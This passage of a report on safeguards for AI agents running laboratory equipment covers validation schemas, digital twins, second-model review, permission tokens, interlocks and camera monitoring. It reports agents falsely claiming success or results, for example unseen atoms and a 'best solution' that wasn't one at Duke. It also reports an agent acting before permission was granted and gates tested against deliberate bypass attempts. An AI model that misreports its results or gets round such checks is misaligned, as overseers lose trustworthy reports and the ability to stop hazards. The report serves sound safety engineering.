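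Even a modest rate of false reports could matter in a long experiment. If one step in 50 failed, and the agent stated a false result after 17% of the failures, a 100-step experiment would have about a 29% chance of containing at least one false result. If the agent did so after only 1% of failures, the chance would be about 2%. These failure rates are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a laboratory should want to measure both how often its equipment fails and how often its agent notices.

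### How far a measurement settles the matter

A measurement can correct an agent's mistake only if it tests what the agent might have got wrong. The microscope's step count correctly recorded the commands, but only the images contained evidence of movement. Similarly, weighing tube A before and after the dilution would show whether about 900 microlitres had been added, since that much water weighs about 0.9 grams, but not whether the liquid was water. Measuring the conductivity as well would help determine that.

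Some faults leave no clear sign in any measurement the agent can take. The bent tip is obvious in a photograph from an ordinary optical microscope, but the agent didn't have one, and its measurements were consistent with other explanations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that laboratories may need extra sensors to give agents information that people get by looking. This seems right, and a camera is cheap compared with most of the equipment it would monitor.

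Somebody also has to interpret the measurement. The agent with the bent tip had a real image and still reported atoms that the operator did not see. Even experts could not decide about the A-Lab's four inconclusive powders from the X-ray patterns, so the laboratory would have needed a different kind of measurement, such as one that identifies the chemical elements. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) regard physical experiments as generally stronger evidence than software tests, but they take the A-Lab case as a sign that success depends on how well a laboratory can identify what it has made.

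The record must also connect each reading to the right sample. Checking that a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would catch an invented number, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a check accepted 87 to 95% of the numbers that agents had taken from the wrong place. Zhou built a stricter system for X-ray astronomy, in which a new measurement can enter a report only if the agent cites the recorded output of an approved tool that contains it. In one run, an agent had calculated two values outside the approved tools, and the final report listed both as "not measured", as a laboratory would want. But Zhou acknowledges that the system shows where a number came from, not whether it is correct, and that an agent could still copy the wrong number from the right output.

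Comparing an agent's answer with its data also fails when the data are incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and automatic checks to compare the agents' answers with what the tools had returned. False answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. Some of the remaining errors are hard to catch this way, because a total calculated from half a table matches the half that the agent received. An independent measurement, such as a count of the rows or the weight of a tube, is better evidence than a second reading of the same tool output.

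Even a perfect measurement can prevent harm only if it is made in time. A conductivity reading after the dilution can still stop someone from using a bad solution, and the laboratory loses only some salt water. To prevent a burn, a temperature reading has to come before someone picks up the vessel.

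## Checks made before the equipment moves

A laboratory can reject or rewrite a wrong protocol without losing a sample if it catches the error before any liquid moves. Software can check that the protocol is complete, run it in a simulation, send it to a second model for review, and block any command that lacks permission. A person can also read the protocol.

The 150 mM salt solution is a good test of these checks. An agent that mistakes the 5 M stock for 1 M requests 1.5 millilitres instead of 0.3, and both volumes look ordinary.

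### Forms that reject a bad experiment

A validation schema is a machine-readable form for an experiment, and software rejects any form with missing, malformed or out-of-range entries. Ginkgo Bioworks' project with GPT-5, published in February 2026, put one between the model and the robots. The project aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses material extracted from cells, rather than living cells, to make proteins.

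GPT-5 designed 384-well plates with 20-microlitre reactions. A plate tested four copies each of 78 recipes, alongside controls and samples of known protein concentration. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a schema with three levels: plate, recipe and ingredient. The software checked the plate's layout and the number and position of its controls. It also checked the number of copies of each recipe, and that the laboratory had each reagent and allowed the volume specified. The schema also listed every reagent's stock concentration, composition and price.

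GPT-5 only filled in the form. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that turned a completed form into robot movements, so the model could not omit a step such as opening a door. The team chose this arrangement so that GPT-5 would work on recipes instead of debugging robot code. People also prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the laboratory remotely.

The paper reports 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes over six rounds of experiments. Its discussion gives larger totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which OpenAI used in its announcement. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its error rate refers to the 480 plates. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as each round needed, because some failed validation.

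Only two of the 480 plates, or about 0.4%, had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed two-microlitre volume of a base solution to make room for other ingredients, which took the reactions over their 20-microlitre limit. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. As a result, each well contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

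This is a good record, and the paper partly credits the schema for it. However, the count includes only flaws that people discovered after the plates had run. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but a mistake that halved one ingredient might only have lowered the protein yield, as many valid but poor recipes did. Even if people found every flaw, two in 480 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

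OpenAI says that validation prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots can't carry out. This fairly describes what a schema does. The paper also says that the schema checked designs for scientific validity, but the plate of glucose and ribose passed it.

Before the team added its new rule, the schema also had a gap that nobody noticed until a plate went wrong. A rule that fixes the total volume would catch the simpler salt error, in which an agent adds 1,000 microlitres of water instead of 900 and makes the total 1,100 microlitres instead of 1,000. It would not catch the wrong stock concentration, because 1.5 and 8.5 millilitres add up to the correct 10 millilitres. A range check would also accept both volumes.

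If the schema lists stock concentrations, software can calculate that 1.5 millilitres of 5 M stock in a total volume of 10 millilitres gives 750 mM, compare this with the 150 mM requested, and reject the design. For this to work, the agent must state its target concentration as well as its volumes, and the listed stock concentration must match what is in the bottle. During the first round, Ginkgo's staff lowered the concentrations of several stocks. If they had changed the bottles but not the list, the software would have approved designs with the wrong amounts of those stocks.

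The staff reformulated the stocks because of a problem that the schema could not have detected. GPT-5 wrote in its early notebook entries that wells that should have been identical varied too much, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean. The recipes were valid, but the dispenser had trouble dispensing some of the liquids, and some ingredients came out of solution as solids. After the change, the median variation on a plate fell to 17%. Averaging four copies of a recipe halves the random error, so the typical uncertainty in a recipe's result fell from at least 20% to about 8.5%.

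The schema did help indirectly, because it required four copies of each recipe. Without them, GPT-5 would have had trouble telling a dispensing error from a bad recipe.

### Rehearsing the protocol in a simulation

A schema checks entries on a form, but many mistakes appear only when the steps run in order. Laboratory staff can look for these mistakes by running the steps in a digital twin, a software model of the equipment. For PRISM, the Argonne system, Hsu and colleagues started from design drawings of each robot and added joints and solid surfaces so that the simulated arms could move and collide. The same software runs the real and simulated laboratories, and only the connections to the robots differ.

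If a simulated arm pushes a plate into a closed lid, the run stops and the language model receives a plain description of which objects collided. The model then rewrites the protocol and the simulation restarts. The simulation also reports an error if a plate is missing from its expected place or an arm can't reach a position.

This worked well for the closed machines. Five of the six models made that mistake in their first protocol for copying DNA, and all five corrected it within three runs. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only two, because after one collision they also corrected the same mistake elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the collision in the error message and then hit the next one. Hsu and colleagues also ran a PRISM protocol on real robots. The DNA multiplied in the test wells and not in the controls, as it should.

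The simulation doesn't include liquids, chemistry or biology, so it missed the seal that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left on a plate. A model that revises a protocol until the error messages stop might avoid a collision by changing the experiment, so a researcher reads each final protocol to check that the corrections haven't made the experiment scientifically unsound.

VERID, the digital twin that Delley and colleagues built at Google, records each well's contents, the liquid's volume and height, the remaining pipette tips and the position of every lid. Before the robot runs a block of commands, the software copies this record and tries the commands on the copy, skipping any waiting time. It can find steps that would draw air from an empty well, overfill a well or pipette into a plate with its lid on. It also applies rules about which chemicals are compatible. VERID is the check that rejected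 the eight pipette tips that were too wide for their trough.

The record carries over from one block to the next, which matters when a run stops halfway. In one experiment, communication with the equipment failed while the robot was working on the last of four dyes, and the agent resumed from that point instead of repeating all four. A simulation that assumed full wells each time could have allowed the robot to draw from a well that the interrupted run had already emptied.

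Yet VERID's simulation also approved the dye dilution that went wrong. It had the right volume for every transfer but could not predict how poorly the liquids would mix. Small errors of this kind compound with each step. Eleven twofold dilutions should make a solution 2,048 times weaker, but at the measured factor of about 1.45 per step, they would make it only about 60 times weaker.

A twin like VERID would probably approve the salt error as well, because the bottle holds enough stock, the tube has enough room, and nothing collides. If the twin's record includes the stock's concentration, the software has the data to calculate the final 750 mM, but someone still has to program it to compare that figure with the target.

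### Asking a model to check the work

A laboratory could ask the model that wrote a protocol to check it. Hsu and colleagues tried this with the simulation switched off. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan with a deliberate flaw: it put two plates in the plate reader at once. On review, the model noticed the conflict and moved the first plate to a transfer station, where it blocked the second. The model fixed that problem on a second review and said the protocol was ready. But the protocol still pushed plates into closed machines, and some plates were facing the wrong way for the arm. The model had reasoned well about where the plates were but missed other physical details. This was one test of a model that is now old, so it only illustrates what self-review can miss.

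A second model might detect more errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, tested this at the Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials. One model converts a written protocol into an ordered list, separating the steps for a person from those for the machine. Ordinary software rules then turn the machine's steps into commands, so that an instruction to wash a plate four times, for example, becomes 34 commands. A second model compares the original text, the list and the commands to find missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order. If it finds a mistake, it sends a description back and the first model tries again, up to three attempts in total.

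The researchers paired each of seven writing models with each of three reviewers and gave every pair the same 30 protocols from commercial test kits. They scored the results against answers prepared by experts and deducted points for invented steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, all seven writers' scores improved. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer, scores hardly changed because these models approved too much. GPT-5 was the best writer, scoring 0.998 before any review, but one of the weaker reviewers, so a laboratory can't assume that the model that writes the best protocols will also be good at checking them.

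Having a second model review a protocol helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Suppose the writer makes a serious error in 5% of protocols and the reviewer misses one in five of these errors. Then 1% of protocols reach the equipment with a serious error. If both models share the misunderstanding behind the errors, the reviewer may miss nearly all of them, which would leave the figure close to 5%.

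Choi and colleagues argue that reviewers from a different model family help because models with different training are less likely to share errors. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick barely improved their own protocols by reviewing them, but they barely improved other models' protocols either, and GPT-5's own protocols had very little to correct. Claude, the only effective reviewer, never reviewed its own protocols. The results better support the paper's other conclusion, that the reviewer's ability to criticise matters more than a difference in family alone.

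Even Claude approved some poor protocols. After three attempts, it had passed about 40% of those written by the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, whose average score was still only about 0.13. The approved protocols would have averaged only about 0.33 (0.13 / 0.40) even if every rejected one had scored zero. The strict scoring may count some harmless differences as errors, but these probably don't explain the whole shortfall. A laboratory would be unwise to use such a weak model to write protocols, but the result is still a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a protocol is correct.

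In its first three rounds, the Ginkgo project also had a language model act as a senior scientist and score GPT-5's designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. The scores rated how promising the designs were, though, and a model that is poor at judging that could still be good at finding mistakes.

In the salt example, both models are missing the same information. If neither the request nor the protocol states the stock's concentration, the reviewer can check only the arithmetic, which is correct. A less capable reviewer with access to the inventory would be more useful here than a more capable one without it.

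In the Korean system, software rules handle the final translation into machine commands. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 write the commands directly, it was slower and less accurate than the rules. It misused pipette tips, gave coordinates that didn't suit the equipment and put steps in the wrong order. As with AutoLabs, the rules can't correct earlier mistakes, and nearly all the remaining errors came from the stage where a model interprets the written protocol.

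### Permission for each command

An agent might still send a command that differs from the plan that passed these checks. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by requiring permission for every request the agent makes. The experiment, at Duke University, holds a charged atom and a charged molecule in place with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control programs but can't contact the equipment directly. It sends its requests to a separate gate, which forwards a request only if it has a token, a permission tied to the exact contents of that request.

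QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, written by the University of Maryland group that worked on the project, describes two ways to obtain a token. Most tokens are issued automatically. The software first checks the program for forbidden instructions, then runs it in a simulation that lists every operation, such as a change in voltage or laser frequency. It compares each operation with the limits that operators have set for that device and blocks the request if any limit is exceeded. If the device has no limits on file, or the simulation fails, the software blocks the request and refers it to a person.

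People issue the other tokens, which are for actions that could do irreversible damage and for instruments that the simulation doesn't cover. A person can allow several repeats with one token and can revoke it later. Because an automatic token works once and only for the program that the software checked, the agent can't obtain approval for one version and run another. Tobias and Wahab proposed a similar safeguard, in which a plan is locked after people approve it.

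Wang and colleagues keep two pieces of equipment out of the agent's control. The gate rejects any program that operates the valve admitting oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and the oven that supplies atoms isn't connected to the agent. Leaving the oven unconnected is the stronger protection, because a mistake in the gate's settings can't give the agent access to it.

The gate approved all 631 legitimate calibration programs in a test set, so the true rate of wrongful rejections is probably below 0.5%. A low rate matters for safety because people tend to find ways around a check that keeps interrupting good work. In tests that included deliberate attempts to get past it, the gate blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, though some gaps remain that the team plans to close. No language model takes part in the decision, so a convincing but false explanation from the agent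 can't affect it.

The protection depends heavily on the limits that operators write. If they limit each laser's power but not the combined power, several lasers could each stay below their own limit and still be too powerful together. If operators tighten a limit, programs that passed under the old one keep their approval until somebody cancels it by hand.

Programs that react to measurements are harder to check because the simulated light detector always returns zero, so the simulation follows only one of the paths a program might take. If a program makes a yes-or-no choice after each of 20 measurements, there could be more than a million paths, too many to simulate in routine use. The gate is therefore meant to reject such programs. This restriction was acceptable for the team's calibrations, which fix every operation in advance, but it would rule out much of the flexibility that makes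 agents attractive.

The gate also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. In one project, an agent that had to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines repeatedly announced that it had found the best solution when it hadn't. Operators also had to point out faulty curve fits that would have exaggerated its success. None of these errors required a command outside the limits. The salt error would pass too, because 1.5 millilitres is within the pump's limit of two.

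### Permission for a whole campaign

An agent that asks for permission at every step can be slow, so a laboratory may prefer to approve a set of limits once and let the agent work within them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026 by a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested this approach with an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent had to find which of 24 reaction mixtures produced the most of a particular dye. People had already prepared the mixtures and four controls.

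Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits on which samples it could measure, by what method, how much liquid it could inject and how many times. A researcher approved these limits and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then worked without asking for approval each time. During one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

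The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, or about 2.6%. One was an attempt to measure a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission. Two would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment, and two came while another session was using the instrument. The other seven involved repeated requests, samples already waiting in the queue, or a full queue. These refusals prevented wasted work and conflicts over the instrument, but none of them stopped a chemical hazard. According to the paper, its checks don't assess whether a proposed experiment is dangerous.

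The limits were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The software had no procedure for amending an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign's record without approval. The change did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But if the limit had been on temperature, an unreviewed typing error could have removed the protection. A laboratory that expects its plans to change needs an approval step for the changes too. The researchers also never tested the emergency stop during the campaign.

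Limits can affect what an agent chooses to do, as well as what it is allowed to do. The Toronto group later replayed the saved measurements to agents with different injection limits. With tight limits, the agent typically measured the best mixture around its seventh injection. When the agent had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached that mixture on its 21st. This was the only run with the generous limit, so it may not be typical. Still, setting a high limit as a precaution could lead to many more operations than the experiment needs, and each one is another chance for something to fail.

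### What human reviewers can catch

All of these systems include human approval at some point, usually for whatever the software can't check. This has worked well in some cases. A researcher noticed the unpeeled seal in PRISM, and operators at Duke recognised misleading results that the agent had accepted. Both times, an expert was closely watching a small number of runs.

Reading every recipe takes much longer in a busy laboratory. The Ginkgo project ran 480 plates in six months, or about 18 a week, with 78 recipes on each. At one minute per recipe, reading them all would take 24 hours a week. Two plates had known flaws, so a reviewer would spend about 312 hours for each flawed plate, and might reasonably start to skim after the first hundred good plates. That would be a poor use of time to save a plate of sugar solution, but it could be justified if the same mistake might cause a fire.

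These studies offer little evidence about how reviewers perform under such a load. Hsu and colleagues describe a mistake that a researcher caught, but they don't measure how many mistakes a tired or hurried reviewer would miss. In the Ginkgo project, people handled the reagents for every plate, yet the two flawed designs were discovered only after the plates had run. *Safe-SDL* warns about approval without real scrutiny, which seems justified, but the warning doesn't establish how many protocols one person can safely review in a day. A laboratory could find out by mixing known errors into the protocols and counting how many its reviewers catch as the workload rises.

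Until then, it makes sense to reserve people's attention for the decisions where it matters most. Wang and colleagues do this by having a person approve sensitive actions while software handles routine ones. In the Toronto system, a person makes one careful decision at the start of a campaign. Approving all 465 of the system's tool calls, at a minute each, would have taken nearly eight hours, and the person would probably have approved many of them without really checking. But a person who approves only once must judge the limits before seeing any results.

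Reviewers can also catch more errors when they see the agent's assumptions. A reviewer asked to approve "transfer 1.5 millilitres of stock" has little reason to object. If the screen also shows that the agent is assuming a 1 M stock, a chemist who made up the bottle last week might remember that it was 5 M. If the correct concentration is already in the laboratory's database, software can find the conflict faster and more reliably, so human review is most useful for facts that nobody has entered.

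### Several checks, one record

A schema, a digital twin and a reviewing model can all catch the salt error if they have the stock's true concentration, but all three may get it from the same database. If the database entry is wrong, the wrong protocol will pass all three checks. For example, if one stock record in 200 is wrong, about one dilution in 200 will be wrong too, no matter how many checks use those records.

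Only separate evidence can reduce that figure. Scanning a barcode confirms that the robot has the intended bottle, but not that the person who filled it used the right amount of salt. A conductivity probe could test the stock before the robot draws from it, and would easily distinguish 5 M salt water from 1 M. Many reagents have no test as quick or cheap, and for those the laboratory still depends on whoever prepared and labeled the bottle.

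## Limits and monitoring while the equipment runs

A protocol can pass every check before it runs and still go wrong because a bottle has the wrong label, a pump blocks or a heater fails to switch off. During the run, safety depends on equipment that rejects dangerous commands, and on sensors and software that detect problems early enough for someone to act.

### Interlocks and fixed limits

An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks or stops an action when a safety condition fails, regardless of any software command. For example, a switch turns off a microwave oven when the door opens. Agilent's *Emergency stops* describes an interlock on the BenchCel, a laboratory robot that handles sample plates. Pressing a red button interrupts the interlock circuit and disables the motors. An agent could keep sending commands and reporting progress, but the motors would have no power.

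Manufacturers build other limits into the machine. According to Hyundai Robotics' *Main Safety Functions*, no part of the company's robots may move faster than 250 millimetres per second in manual mode, so a person half a metre away has two seconds to step back. This limit doesn't protect someone who reaches towards a robot that is running a program. Physical stoppers can also restrict the area the arm can reach.

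Relief valves and rupture disks protect pressure vessels without electronics, by opening or bursting when the pressure gets too high. *Safe-SDL* treats them as the last layer of defence because they work even if the whole control system has failed. It also recommends limiting the energy in a process so that the materials would stay at temperatures they can withstand even if all cooling failed.

Interlocks can fail too, so engineers often duplicate them. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and a separate emergency stop. Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, built an emergency stop with two channels that read the button independently and run on different kinds of processor. If each channel failed once in 1,000 uses and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a million uses. Using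 different processors makes it less likely that one design fault disables both channels, though a broken button could still do so.

An interlock responds only to the condition it senses. A door switch will stop a robot when someone opens the door, but it won't stop the robot from dispensing salt water that is five times too strong. The people who set the limits must also keep the agent from changing them, as the Boston College team did when it withheld control of the drive voltage from its microscope agent.

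### A limit that acts before the edge

A simple cut-out turns a heater off at 80 °C, but the vessel may already hold enough heat for the temperature to keep rising. *Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, proposes a controller that starts to intervene earlier.

*Safe-SDL* begins with the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that means the stated conditions within which an automated system may operate. It describes the laboratory by a list of numbers, *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of materials. Each limit becomes a function *c*(*x*), and the laboratory is inside its domain when every such function is zero or less. For a heater with a limit of 80 °C, *c* = *T* − 80, where *T* is the temperature. Other functions can separate incompatible chemicals, keep a robot arm out of certain areas or require one step to come before another.

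The controller then needs a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the heater, *h* = 80 − *T*, the number of degrees left before the limit. The rule is that *h* may not fall faster than a chosen rate that shrinks to zero at the edge:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

When the agent requests a power setting, the controller chooses the permitted setting closest to the request. It therefore leaves a safe request unchanged and reduces an unsafe one only as far as necessary.

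Take an invented heater whose power, *u*, runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full). With time in seconds, the temperature of the liquid follows

d*T*/d*t* = −0.001(*T* − 25) + 0.5*u*

The first term is the heat lost to a room at 25 °C, and the second is the heat supplied. If α(*h*) is 0.02*h*, the temperature may rise by at most 0.02(80 − *T*) degrees per second.

At 40 °C, the rule allows a rise of 0.8 degrees per second. Full power would produce 0.485, so the controller allows a request for full power. At 75 °C, the rule allows a rise of 0.1. The liquid is losing 0.05 degrees per second to the room, so the heater may supply 0.15, and the controller cuts a request for full power to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 of full power. At 80 °C, it allows 0.11 of full power, just enough to replace the lost heat. An agent that wrongly believed the limit was 200 °C could request full power indefinitely without taking the liquid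 past 80 °C.

A weaker heater would achieve the same thing without software. If it could supply at most 0.055 degrees per second, heat loss would balance it exactly at 80 °C. But it would take about 40 minutes to bring the liquid from 25 °C to 75 °C, while the stronger heater with the controller would take less than two and a half minutes. Laboratories that can wait that long should probably choose the weaker heater.

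### When the equation is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the equation includes every important source of heat. Suppose the agent has chosen the wrong reagent, and a reaction in the vessel adds another 0.2 degrees per second. At 75 °C, the controller still allows a power of 0.3 and predicts a rise of 0.1 degrees per second, but the temperature rises at 0.3 degrees per second. The liquid passes 80 °C, and by about 83 °C the controller has turned the heater off completely. The liquid keeps warming because the reaction adds 0.2 degrees per second and only about 0.06 is lost to the room. If the reaction continued at that rate, the temperature would climb towards 225 °C.

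Software could detect at 75 °C that the liquid was warming three times as fast as predicted. An alarm would give people some time, but this heater cannot cool the liquid. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that barrier functions work only where the controls can affect the danger enough, and that new reactions may require cautious assumptions about how much heat they release. For an unfamiliar reaction, active cooling or a very small quantity of reagent would protect people better than a more elaborate formula.

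Errors in measurement and timing also weaken the guarantee. If the thermometer read five degrees low, the controller would let the liquid settle at almost 85 °C. If the controller updated the power only once a minute, a setting of 0.3 chosen at 75 °C would heat the liquid to nearly 81 °C before the next update.

### Confirming one step before the next

Laboratory commands arrive one at a time, and conditions can change between them. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a procedure called CRUTD (create, read, undergo, test and do). It is modelled on database transactions, which either finish completely or change nothing.

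Suppose the agent asks to heat a liquid to 75 °C. The software logs the request with the agent's reasoning, reserves the heater so that no other program can use it, and reads the sensors. It then simulates the whole change in a digital twin and checks the result against the limits, because a temperature can pass through a dangerous value on its way to a safe one. If the request passes, the heater starts. The software aborts the step if the readings differ too much from the prediction. It confirms that the liquid has reached 75 °C, within a tolerance, before it releases the heater.

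This confirmation is a good defence against false success reports, because the next step can't begin on the agent's report alone. But it compares the result with what the agent intended, so it can miss a mistake in the intention itself. An agent that mistook a 5 M stock for 1 M would intend to dispense 1.5 millilitres, and a scale would confirm that amount even though it contained five times as much solute as the agent intended.

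The comparison with databases is also weaker when a step fails halfway. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback", but software can't take half a dose of acid back out of a beaker the way it can cancel a half-finished bank transfer.

Most of *Safe-SDL* is still a proposal. Version 1.0 sets out the theory and leaves deployment results to later versions. Other groups have built parts of it. UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, checks a planned step against its rules and resources, carries it out, and then checks the sensors. Osprey, the accelerator software from Berkeley, asks people to approve plans. The developers of Safe-ROS, a robot safety system, used mathematical proof to check requirements such as stopping within a set time after detecting an obstacle. *Safe-SDL* presents these systems as validation of its framework, but each supports a different part. Nobody has published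 a test of barrier functions and the full transaction working together in a laboratory run by an agent.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard places limits in each device's driver. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Each driver offers a few basic commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that the standard works with other companies' models and open-source ones, so a laboratory could change models and keep its drivers.

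Users can describe in everyday language things the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write these descriptions themselves or have an agent interview them. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

This is useful because much of this information is otherwise only in paper manuals or the memory of whoever runs the machine, but it also allows new errors. A user might forget a limit or type 800 instead of 80, and an agent conducting the interview might misunderstand an answer. If that agent then operated the device, it would be working within limits based on its own mistake. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how a user's sentence becomes an enforced numerical limit. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the early projects, reports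 that neither the text of the standard nor a written security model was public in late August. Until they are, a laboratory would be wise to compare the reference file with the manufacturer's manual and test each limit with something harmless.

An agent is too slow to reason about every movement of a fast instrument, so the standard lets it write a fixed script that combines commands to one or more devices and runs without the agent. The script handles only the situations the agent anticipated.

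### Results from the first laboratories

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports the most thorough test of such a script, the company's laser controller. After a disturbance, a laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still look stable, so it is easy to report a success that didn't happen. Four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, which, according to noze, worked 58% of the time. Claude then developed a new script by trying out recoveries, often overnight, on a test system worth about $700,000.

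The engineers caused 700 disturbances, 100 each of seven kinds, without specifying the kind to the script. The script restored the correct frequency 695 times, or 99.3%. The hardest recoveries took 10 to 14 seconds, while an expert needs five to ten minutes. The script reported success only when one signal showed that the laser was stable and a separate measurement showed the right wavelength. It never falsely reported success, even in the five failures. QuEra attributes those failures to a condition of the test equipment.

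The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the project, and the system recovered it every time. These recoveries are valuable evidence because nobody chose the faults, but 43 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 7%.

According to QuEra's announcement (2026), engineers reviewed every step of the script's development and decided what counted as proof. A laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. Claude could not diagnose hardware faults, according to noze.

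Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested an agent that coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. According to noze, they created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, but the system could detect all six faults before the run began. The test didn't cover faults such as a plate that slips while the arm is carrying it or a bottle with the wrong contents.

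The foaming samples at Genentech show why limits on individual commands aren't enough. Claude was adjusting how fast a robot pipetted water and a protein solution. The protein solution formed bubbles, which upset the liquid sensors and changed the volume drawn up. Claude at first took this for a software problem. It tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam, as *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) also reports. Researchers told Claude that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run.

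The harm came from repetition, so each retry could have been within the robot's limits. The microscope agent made a similar mistake when it responded to a jammed motor with longer moves. A laboratory could cap the number of retries and require a new measurement, or a person's approval, before the agent repeats a step that could worsen the problem.

### A camera on the pipette

A liquid handler can stay within every limit and still dispense nothing. Some expensive models detect this by measuring the air pressure in each pipette. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensor. *AEGIS* describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that adds monitoring with a webcam and a laptop.

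Before a run, a language model checks the program against 22 rules, such as changing the pipette tip between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. The researchers tested five models on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. Two of the other 11, taken from Opentrons' own tutorials, turned out to reuse tips improperly, which left nine correct programs. With the rules, every model found all 13 planted errors and wrongly flagged one to three of the nine correct programs. Without the rules, the models still found every planted error but wrongly flagged three to eight of the nine.

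During the run, the camera records the pipette as it draws up liquid, moves, dispenses and lifts away. A statistical model of normal pipetting flags unusual wells, and a language model that can interpret images decides whether to pause the robot. In recorded tests, the statistical model caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64%). It found five of the six cases in which the pipette dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles. It also flagged six of ten normal wells, so the researchers don't let it pause the robot by itself.

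They then tested the whole system on a working robot, with five runs for each fault. The table shows in how many of the five runs the system caught the fault, first when the language model examined only the wells that the statistical model had flagged, and then when it examined every well after the first six.

| Fault | Liquid | Flagged wells only | Every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 | Not tested |
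| Incomplete dispensing | Red dye | 3 | 5 |
| Incomplete dispensing | Yellow dye | 3 | 5 |
| Incomplete dispensing | Water | 0 | 1 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 | 2 |

Water and salt water are nearly invisible in a transparent tip, so the system would probably miss a short delivery in the dilution example. A better camera would help somewhat. The researchers also suggest photographing the plate from above after the run, and a scale would work for larger volumes. Examining every well raised the estimated cost from $1.63 to $10.33 per 96-well plate, which is a small expense for patient samples but wasteful for food colouring.

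The system also uses the first six wells of each run as its standard for normal operation. It can tolerate one bad well among them. But if a pipette is partly blocked from the start, the system may learn to treat the fault as normal.

The robot paused an average of 13.3 seconds after the failed dispensing. Capturing the images took about four seconds and the language model took 5.5, and the robot then continued until it reached a point where it could pause. If it was using the same tip for several wells, it might already have contaminated the next one. At full power, the invented heater would warm a liquid at 40 °C by about six degrees in 13 seconds. A monitor this slow can save much of a plate, but dangers that develop faster need a controller or an interlock. *Safe-SDL* gives an extreme example, a heating method that takes materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

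### How well models recognise a robot's failure

Robot arms can fail in more ways than pipettes, and general-purpose models have been poor at detecting these failures. *LabRobFail* tested the models by giving them a series of images from each attempt at a simulated chemistry task, such as pouring from a flask or closing a drying oven. The simulator introduced faults such as slipping objects, skipped steps and unsafe handling.

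In 52.34% of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether something had gone wrong, which is hardly better than chance. The best general-purpose model tested, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 59.50%. When asked which image first showed the failure, GPT-5.4 was right 15.88% of the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The researchers then trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on their simulated failures. It detected failures with 90.83% accuracy in familiar settings, but 71.02% when both the objects and the surroundings were new. Its accuracy at finding the moment of failure fell from 77.21% to 41.41% under the same change. A laboratory that bought new glassware or moved a robot to another room might therefore weaken its monitor without noticing.

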